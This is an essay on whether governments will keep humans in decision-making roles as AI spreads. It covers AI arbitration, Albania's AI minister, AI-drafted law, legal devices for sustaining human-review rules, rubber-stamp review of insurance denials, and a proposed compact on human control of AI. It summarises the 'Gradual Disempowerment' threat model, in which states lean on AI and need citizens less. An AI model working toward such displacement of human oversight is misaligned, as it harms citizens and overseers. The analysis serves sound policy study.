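An official at the association told the law firm Akin Gump that the human arbitrator "remains responsible for the decision and the signed award" (*International Arbitration*). The consultancy Alvarez & Marsal (2026) gives projected savings of 20 to 35 per cent in time and 30 to 50 per cent in cost. If those projections are about right, companies can save a lot while keeping a human arbitrator, so they have less reason to look for a seat that would let them remove one. At the launch, AAA-ICDR also announced plans to extend the service to other industries and larger claims.

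Some practitioners want to go further. Doria (2025), in *AAA's AI Arbitrator*, calls the service a cautious first step and argues that parties should eventually be able to choose fully autonomous decisions. The human review could also become nominal without any change in the law if arbitrators began signing drafts after reading them for only a few minutes.

In April 2026, the Quebec Superior Court annulled an arbitration award for a similar reason, in the first publicly reported case of its kind. The claimants had sought about C$1.2 million from a public health authority, and the arbitrator had dismissed their claim as too late. Every legal source he cited was fictitious. He told *Global Arbitration Review* that he had written the award himself, then asked a legal AI tool for supporting authorities and did not check them. The judge held that he had improperly delegated his decision.

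The provision the judge applied closely resembles one in the New York Convention, as Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* explains, so courts elsewhere may find the ruling useful. But the ruling rested partly on the parties' right to a decision by the arbitrator they had selected, an argument that would not help a company that knowingly selected software. The next case may also be harder to detect, because invented sources exposed this arbitrator and a better tool would have cited real ones.

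### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that Diella, a chatbot that had been answering questions on the government's services website, would join his cabinet. He promised that public tenders would become "100% incorruptible". Diella's formal title is Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence, according to McCarthy Tétrault's *Albania Makes History with AI Cabinet Member* (2025).

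Rama is legally responsible for Diella. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) reports that the constitution requires every cabinet member to be a natural person and that Diella was not among the ministers the president approved. A presidential decree instead gives Rama "responsibility for the establishment and functioning of the virtual minister". The president's office's explanation in Euronews Albania's *How Will the Appointment of the ‘Virtual Minister’ Be Carried Out?* suggests that this provision is in the earlier decree appointing Rama. The software therefore has the title while a human keeps the legal power, which is the reverse of a nominal human decision.

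In October 2025 DW found no evidence that Diella, Albania's AI minister, took any real decisions. By August 2026 the government had still not fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). By then prosecutors were investigating the agency that built Diella and had accused senior officials of rigging tenders and taking kickbacks, though the allegations did not concern Diella's development. Still, even if software cannot take bribes, it offers limited protection against corruption when the people who choose its data and instructions can be bribed.

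Rama has promoted Diella abroad, telling the United Nations General Assembly in September 2026 that Albania had created it to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable, as Zëri's *Rama* (2026) reported. But there is no sign that Diella has drawn business to Albania or that another government has appointed a software minister in response. Albania also has a strong reason to keep people responsible, because it hopes to join the European Union by 2030 and has pledged to bring its law into line with the Union's.

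### Drafting laws in the Emirates

The United Arab Emirates has planned more practical work for AI. In April 2025 its cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office, whose AI system is meant to link the country's laws to court rulings and public services, track the laws' effects and suggest amendments. The prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, forecast that the system could make lawmaking up to 70 per cent faster, though faster drafting may not mean better laws.

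The Emirates did not have to drop a requirement that humans decide in order to do this. Constitutions usually specify who must approve a law but seldom who may draft it. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, in Brazil, passed an ordinance on water meters without knowing that ChatGPT had written it. The rules required only that the councillors vote on it.

The Emirates compete openly for foreign companies, and being able to update business law quickly may help. But companies also go there for low taxes and the free zones, and there is no good way yet to isolate the effect of AI drafting. It would be equally hard to tell whether other governments were copying the Emirates, because any government short of legal drafters has its own reason to use AI.

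Control over drafting can still matter more than the final vote. In *The Chancellor Trap*, Niu (2026) compares AI systems to the officials who handled paperwork for Chinese emperors. After a rebellion in the eighth century, the Tang emperors used palace eunuchs to carry military orders because the regular civil service was slow. The emperor kept the final say, but the eunuchs gradually gained the power to send some reports ahead of others, and so to influence which problems he dealt with. A parliament that approves AI drafts could end up in the same position, and whoever configures the system would have much of the real power.

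### Could states that need fewer people outcompete the rest?

One argument for expecting governments to remove people from public office does not depend on anyone moving. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that AI could weaken the link between states and their citizens in roughly this way:

1. States have served their people partly because they needed them as taxpayers, workers, officials and soldiers.
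2. AI may come to do much of this work and generate much of the tax revenue.
3. Countries that rely on people for defence, economic development or regulation may fall behind countries that give AI systems more power.
4. The countries that pull ahead need their citizens less, so they have less reason to listen to them.

This is selection between states. A country that keeps human tax inspectors loses power to its rivals even if no taxpayer leaves, and then either copies those rivals or declines.

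There is historical evidence that a government's dependence on its citizens affects how it treats them. Kulveit and colleagues cite research on how rulers' need for taxes and soldiers helped produce more responsive governments, and on "rentier states", which get much of their income from sources such as oil and depend less on their citizens. But political scientists still dispute how much oil itself weakens democracy. Norway, for example, was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

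The claim that states with human officials will fall behind is mostly conjecture. Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to expect it, such as quicker administration and the advantage of moving first in military technology, but no example of a state that overtook a rival by replacing its officials. The best support comes from narrow military tasks. Since the 1980s, warships have carried guns that can automatically detect and shoot at incoming missiles, because sailors may be too slow and a navy that required a human decision for each shot might lose the ship.

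A country could keep human judges without losing a war, because courts do not have to work at the speed of missiles and a government can automate its air defences without automating its courts. Conquest has also been rare since 1945, so inefficient states usually survive. Governments may still copy a rival because they fear falling behind, as American states seem to have done with environmental enforcement, and that fear is likely to be strongest in defence.

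*Gradual Disempowerment* also depends on the assumption that AI will keep progressing without interruption. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they combine this uninterrupted progress with a gradual loss of human influence. They leave little room for a serious failure that makes a government change course.

### What human officials may be worth

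Human officials may also make a state stronger. Kulveit and colleagues themselves note that governments depend on widespread voluntary compliance, even for collecting taxes. The American tax agency spent about 34 cents to collect each $100 in 2023. If software did all the agency's work for free, the government would save about 0.34 per cent of revenue, and an equal fall in tax payments would cancel the saving. It is unknown whether people would pay less to a tax office without human officials. Software might also bring in more money by catching more evasion.

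The value of consent is clearer in commercial disputes, where companies can refuse a tribunal they do not trust. The American Arbitration Association needs both sides to opt in, so it has to persuade the likely loser as well as the likely winner. Criminal defendants cannot refuse a court, so a government that gave them a software judge would not lose them to a competing court, though it might face more appeals, protests and lost votes.

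The best evidence on correcting errors is from Australia's Robodebt scheme. From 2015 the government estimated welfare recipients' fortnightly income by averaging their annual earnings, and automatically demanded repayment from people who seemed to have been overpaid, with much less checking by officials than before. The averaging method was unlawful. The government had claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people by the time it abandoned the method in 2019, and it then had to refund what it had collected. The scheme used a crude formula, and a capable AI system might have made far fewer mistakes. Having human staff also didn't guarantee a correction, since some warned their superiors early on and the scheme continued.

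Niu's research suggests that such failures may be harder to see in well-run states. In data from 2016 to 2024, countries with more capable and more digital governments had fewer publicly visible AI failures, after adjusting for the growth of their AI sectors. These governments may have made fewer mistakes or dealt with more of them internally, and a count of public incidents doesn't show which. A country that removed its human officials might therefore appear to have a good record because the people who would have reported the mistakes were gone, and other governments could copy it on the basis of that record.

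## What can keep a human requirement in place when other jurisdictions drop it?

If firms gain little by leaving, a government can keep its human-decision requirement after its neighbours drop theirs. Four legal devices can keep that gain small, and governments have tried all four on other kinds of rules.

Several American states require a physician to decide insurance denials. Suppose Ohio has this rule and neighbouring Indiana drops it. To use invented figures, an Ohio insurer denies 100,000 claims a year, and doctors paid $150 an hour spend ten minutes on each. Their time costs the insurer $25 a denial, or $2.5 million a year.

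| Device | Ohio's rule on denials | Where governments have tried it |
|---|---|---|
| A connecting factor that firms cannot move | A physician must decide every denial that affects an Ohio resident | Online gambling in Britain |
| A reserved market | Only insurers whose physicians work in Ohio may sell policies there | American coastal shipping |
| Refusal of recognition | A denial without a physician has no legal effect, so the insurer must pay | European company law, until 1999 |
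| A common floor | Ohio and Indiana agree that both will require a physician | Seafarers' working conditions and corporate tax |

### Following the customer

If Ohio's rule protects everyone who lives in Ohio, an insurer can't avoid it by moving its claims department to Indiana. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) points out that the EU's AI Act works the same way, as does European data law.

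Britain brought online gambling companies based outside Britain under its rules by changing the connecting factor. Under a 2005 act, an online gambling company needed a British licence only if it had equipment in Britain. Most of the companies that served British gamblers operated from places such as Gibraltar, where taxes were much lower. In 2014 Parliament switched to the customer's location, so any company that took bets from people in Britain needed a British licence and owed British tax on what it won from them. An association of Gibraltar companies challenged the licensing rule in court and lost.

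The companies could stay in Gibraltar, but doing so no longer let them avoid British tax or regulation. Britain then raised its tax on online casino games from 15 per cent to 21 per cent in 2019 and to 40 per cent in April 2026. It probably would not have done so if it had expected the business to escape by moving abroad.

This device costs the government little beyond supervising firms abroad. In gambling, its main weakness is unlicensed websites, which pay no tax and follow no rules. Health insurers would find it harder to operate without a license because they need contracts with local hospitals, but they might exploit loose wording in the rule. For example, an employer based in Indiana can buy one policy there that also covers its workers in Ohio, so Ohio would have to base its rule on where the patient lives, not where the insurer issued the policy. Federal law would still prevent Ohio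 from applying the rule to employers that pay their workers' medical bills themselves.

### Reserving the home market

The Jones Act of 1920 controls who may supply a market. A ship that carries cargo between two points in the United States must be built in the country and owned and crewed by American citizens (Congressional Research Service, *Shipping Under the Jones Act*, 2019). A Liberian tanker can take fuel from Houston to Rotterdam but not from Houston to Boston.

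The American crew rule has survived for more than a century, while Norway gave up a similar rule within about fifteen years of the tanker market's collapse. Norwegian ships mostly carried cargo between other countries, and an owner who changed flag could keep the same customers, but an American owner who does so loses the right to carry coastal cargo.

The act has done much less to preserve the fleet. The number of oceangoing ships that qualify fell from 434 in 1950 to 99 in 2018, when they employed about 3,380 mariners. By April 2026 there were 92, according to the Maritime Administration's *United States-Flag Privately-Owned Merchant Fleet Report* (2026). The country has another 96 oceangoing merchant ships that do not qualify, and 60 of those are in a federal programme that pays owners to keep them available to the military.

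Much of the cargo went to railways and pipelines. The remaining ships almost all serve Alaska, Hawaii and Puerto Rico, where customers have few alternatives. Shipowners also developed a seagoing barge with a tug hinged to its stern, which needs a far smaller crew than a tanker. These barges now carry more coastal cargo than the ships do. A reserved market can therefore keep a requirement in force while customers find substitutes that use less of the labour the requirement was meant to protect.

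*Impacts of the Jones Act on US Petroleum Markets* (Kellogg and Sweeney, 2025) estimates that without the act, petrol on the East Coast would have been 63 cents a barrel cheaper in 2018–19, or 1.5 cents a gallon. American consumers would have gained $769 million a year and producers would have lost $367 million, for a net gain of about $403 million. EconoFact, a website on which economists explain policy, puts the extra shipping costs at $200 million a year. Neither estimate isolates the cost of the crews. The act also requires American-built ships, which are far more expensive than foreign ones, so the crew rule alone costs less than the act as a whole.

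Shippers tried to get round the rule early on. In 1891 one sent 250 kegs of nails from New York to the Los Angeles area via Antwerp, using a foreign ship for each leg, apparently because this was cheaper than a single trip on an American ship. A court found it legal, and Congress banned the practice two years later. Shippers then sent goods bound for Alaska to Vancouver by rail and onwards in foreign ships, which Congress tried to stop with the 1920 act.

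The government can also suspend the rule itself. In March 2026, after war with Iran had effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz, the Department of Homeland Security opened coastal routes to foreign ships carrying hundreds of types of energy and farm products. *The Jones Act Waiver of 2026* (Lewis, 2026) calls this one of the broadest waivers in the history of such laws. It is also the act's longest, according to *White House to Extend Jones Act Shipping Waiver* (MarineLink, 2026). That article counts about 300 individual waivers under the original terms and 48 under narrower terms since August. In November the government extended the waiver by another 90 days, with case-by-case approval (Schuler, 2026, *Jones Act Waiver Extended Another 90 Days*).

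The waiver gives some idea of how much trade the Jones Act had prevented. On many routes, tankers using the waiver delivered more energy cargoes in months than Jones Act ships had in years, according to *The Jones Act Waiver by the Numbers* (Grabow, 2026). Grabow works for the Cato Institute, which opposes the act, and wartime trade may not be typical. But a long waiver could reduce American shipbuilding activity by $2.6 billion, according to a study by the consultancy PwC, reported in The Maritime Executive. The Transportation Institute, which represents American shipping companies, commissioned the study.

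Ohio would probably have similar problems if it reserved its insurance market for companies with claims departments in the state. Some insurers would leave rather than set one up, and premiums would rise. More employers would start paying medical bills themselves, much as shippers turned to railways. Ohio would gain some jobs for doctors, but patients would be no better protected than if the human requirement applied to everyone living in the state.

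### Refusing recognition

A government can also refuse to give legal effect to a decision or a company that lacks the required human. This could work well for insurance denials. If an Ohio court treats a denial made without a physician as void, the insurer has to pay the claim. Suppose the average denied claim is $800. Leaving out the physician saves the insurer $25 per denial, so it saves money overall only if fewer than about 3 per cent of patients successfully challenge their denials. Ohio would need to tell patients whether a physician made the decision, since they could not otherwise know that they had grounds for a challenge.

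Refusing to recognize a whole company is more disruptive, because its customers, employees and creditors may suffer too. European governments nevertheless refused recognition for a long time, and the *Centros* case shows what happened when they had to stop. A Danish couple formed a company in England, where they needed almost no capital, and applied to register a branch in Denmark. The company had never traded. Denmark required 200,000 kroner of capital for a company of this kind, and its authorities refused to register the branch because they thought the couple were avoiding that rule.

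In *Centros Ltd v Erhvervs- og Selskabsstyrelsen* (1999), the European Court of Justice held that Denmark's refusal violated the couple's freedom to establish a business in another member state. Denmark could still act against fraud, but choosing the country with the easiest company law was not in itself fraud.

Founders responded quickly. *Corporate Mobility Comes to Europe* estimates that people in other member states set up more than 44,000 British companies between the end of 2002 and 2005, over 20,000 of them from Germany. The rate was 8.4 times as high in 2002–2004 as in 1997–1999. In *Where Do Firms Incorporate?* (2007), Becht, Mayer and Wagner attribute the choice of Britain mainly to minimum capital rules and set-up costs in the founders' own countries.

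Many governments then reduced or abolished their minimum capital rules, according to Gelter (2024), which compiled the rules of 31 European countries from 1995 to 2020. *Centros and Defensive Regulatory Competition* suggests that these rules were especially exposed to competition because every founder has to find the capital at the start and anyone can compare the amounts, while differences in directors' liability are harder to see and affect only some companies. The competition was defensive because most governments wanted to keep their own founders and had little hope of attracting foreign ones.

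The changes also seem to have worked. *Does Charter Competition Foster Entrepreneurship?* compared countries before and after reforms in Spain, France, Hungary, Germany and Poland, and found that the reforms made domestic companies considerably more popular, especially where governments had cut or abolished minimum capital requirements.

This is the clearest example of the feared sequence in European company law, but it may not strictly have been a race to the bottom. Scholars and the World Bank had criticized minimum capital as inefficient, and the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Minimum Capital and Cross-Border Firm Formation in Europe* (2024) describes the new freedom to incorporate abroad as only a contributing factor. Some governments may have been glad to drop the rule. Denmark introduced a company that needed one krone of capital in 2014 and abolished it in 2019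 because of misuse, although it also cut the requirement for ordinary private companies to 40,000 kroner.

Under *Centros*, if one member state allowed companies with no human directors, the others would probably have to recognize them unless they could show that a human director served an important public interest. A government might argue that somebody has to be answerable in court, but the judges in that case rejected a comparable argument from Denmark about protecting creditors.

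### Agreeing a common floor

Governments that do not want to undercut one another can agree on a minimum standard. They then have to deal with countries that refuse to join and members that sign but do not comply.

The Maritime Labour Convention, which the International Labour Organization adopted in 2006, sets minimum standards for seafarers' contracts, rest, food, accommodation and medical care. More than 100 countries have ratified it, including those with the leading open registers, and together they register well over 90 per cent of the world's shipping. They must treat ships from countries that have not ratified it no more favourably than ships from those that have. Ships from non-ratifying countries therefore face the same inspections in their ports as any others, and their flag states gain little by staying out.

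To win such wide agreement, the convention left gaps in its minimum standards. It requires every ship to have enough seafarers on board but, like the IMO's principles on safe manning, doesn't specify a number. Some owners also ignore their duties. Since 2017 ships have had to carry insurance that covers pay for stranded crews and their travel home, yet the International Transport Workers' Federation counted more than 300 abandoned ships in 2024, a record at the time.

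The 15 per cent minimum corporate tax, which more than 135 countries agreed in 2021, has a stronger way of dealing with holdouts. It covers multinational groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million. Suppose a group earns $100 million in a country that taxes profits at 5 per cent. Ignoring a deduction for staff and buildings there, the group owes another 10 per cent, or $10 million, and governments may collect it in this order:

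1. The country where the group earned the profit can collect the $10 million itself.
2. If it does not, the country of the group's parent company can.
3. If neither does, other countries where the group operates can share the money.

A low-tax country that refuses to join the global minimum tax gives up revenue to other governments without lowering any large multinational's total tax bill. Bermuda, which had no corporate income tax, introduced one of 15 per cent for large multinationals in 2025. Ireland had already raised its rate for them from 12.5 to 15 per cent.

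The agreement was less able to bind its largest member, the United States, which had its own minimum tax on foreign profits and objected to other countries taxing American groups. In 2025 Congress considered a retaliatory tax on investors from countries that did so. In January 2026 the participating countries agreed to exempt groups with American parents from the second and third steps. They also allowed more generous tax incentives for companies with real staff or production in a country. American groups still owe any top-up tax that a country charges on profits earned there. But if that country repealed its tax, no other country in the agreement could use the second or third step to collect the difference from an American group. The group would owe only whatever the United States charged, so low-tax countries may again be able to attract American groups.

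A compact on insurance denials could copy the tax. Each member state would charge an insurer $25 for every denial it made in a non-member state without a physician. Indiana's insurers would then save nothing by leaving physicians out, and Indiana would have no reason to stay out of the compact. But American courts might well object to Ohio charging for decisions about patients in Indiana, and a large state such as Texas could demand an exemption in return for joining.

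Ohio can protect its own patients without a compact, because a rule based on where patients live is less burdensome and requires nobody else's consent. A compact would be more useful for rules that depend on where a company or ship is registered, such as requirements for human directors or minimum crews. No single government controls those registrations, and refusing to recognize them disrupts trade.

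### When the human only signs

None of these devices helps if the doctor approves whatever the software recommends. ProPublica's report on Cigna suggests that this already happens.

Research on how well people check automated decisions has produced mixed results. In a 1999 experiment, the psychologist Linda Skitka and two colleagues had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight. Students without an automated aid responded correctly to 97 per cent of certain events, while those whose aid failed to flag the same events responded correctly to 59 per cent. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes another experiment in which people saw a computer's score before deciding. They anchored on the score, their decisions became no more accurate, and in some conditions racial disparities widened. It also warns that reviewers with too many cases end up rubber-stamping decisions.

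Telling reviewers to be careful may not be enough. *Confirmation bias* (2025) presents two studies of people who checked an AI system that was usually right, and concludes that it is difficult to give such people useful help. The problem may get worse as software improves, because a reviewer who finds one mistake in a thousand files has little reason to expect one in the next file.

Judges seem less prone to relying too much on automated advice. *Man and machine* (2026) reviews studies of judges who receive a computer's estimate of a defendant's risk. The estimates had a very modest effect at most, and the studies did not suggest that judges relied on them too much. In one study, the estimates' influence declined over time. But judges are independent of whoever supplies the software, whereas a doctor who reviews denials usually works for the insurer, which saves money when the doctor agrees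 quickly. Workload also affects how far people rely on automated advice, so the evidence on judges probably has little bearing on a doctor with hundreds of denials to sign.

A regulator can test whether the review is real, most easily by checking how much time reviewers have. If the Ohio insurer employs one reviewing doctor for 1,800 hours a year, that doctor has just over a minute for each of the 100,000 denials. Spending ten minutes on each would take more than nine full-time doctors. The regulator can work this out from the payroll without looking at any files.

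Reversal rates are harder to interpret, because if doctors overturn only 0.5 per cent of the software's denials, either the software is very good or the doctors are not checking it. Appeals are a second measure. The health research group KFF found that insurers in Medicare Advantage, the private version of America's public insurance for older people, denied 3.2 million requests for advance approval in 2023. Patients appealed fewer than 12 per cent of those denials, but almost 82 per cent of the appeals succeeded at least in part. This suggests that many of the denials were poor decisions, although patients probably appeal the strongest cases and often send new documents.

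*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proposes a more informative record for people who check what software has read from financial documents. It separates four results:

- the reviewer corrects a mistake by the software
- the reviewer accepts a mistake
- the reviewer changes something that was right
- the reviewer passes an unclear case to someone else

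It would also record the time taken and the reason for each action. The same categories would suit insurance denials, but somebody has to know the right answer to count the mistakes that reviewers accept. A regulator could have independent doctors re-examine a random sample of approved denials. It could also plant test files with known errors, as airports do when they insert images of weapons into X-ray scans of bags. If the reviewing doctors caught the error in only 20 of 200 planted files, the true rate at which they catch errors would probably be between 6 and 14 per cent, far too low for a real review. At $25 a file, the test would use $5,000 of their time.

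Firms will try to meet whatever target the regulator sets. A minimum review time encourages doctors to leave files open while they do something else, and a minimum reversal rate encourages them to overturn denials at random. Test files planted among real ones are harder to game if reviewers cannot recognize them.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists ways to make reviewers more careful, such as having them reach their own judgement before they see the software's and give a reason whether they agree or disagree with it. These steps take time, which raises firms' costs and gives them a stronger reason to leave. A government that wants careful review therefore needs a rule that firms cannot escape by moving.

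### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed an international agreement on human control of AI. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027 and wants it to adopt a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims:

1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
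2. Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly to governments and the public.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
4. The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham mainly worries that AI systems may soon improve themselves with little or no human direction. The government's AI Security Institute has warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The compact is therefore mostly about the developers of advanced AI. Its first aim would require that people be able to stop a system, but not that a person make any particular decision. An insurer's software could meet all four aims and still deny 100,000 claims without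 a doctor's involvement.

The proposed compact is also unlikely to bind anyone as it stands. The announcement mentions no treaty, inspections or penalties, and G20 declarations are political commitments that no court enforces. The AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, but only for discussion. The compact has nothing like the Maritime Labour Convention's rule on ships from countries outside it, or the minimum tax rule that lets other countries collect what a holdout does not. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that Britain needs the support of both the United States and China, and the tax agreement shows how much a country of that size can demand.

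Voluntary standards sometimes become binding later, as the International Maritime Organization plans for its code on autonomous ships. For now, Britain is putting international agreement ahead of a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). A British patient or borrower who wants a person to review an automated decision must still rely on data protection law, which the agreement would not change.
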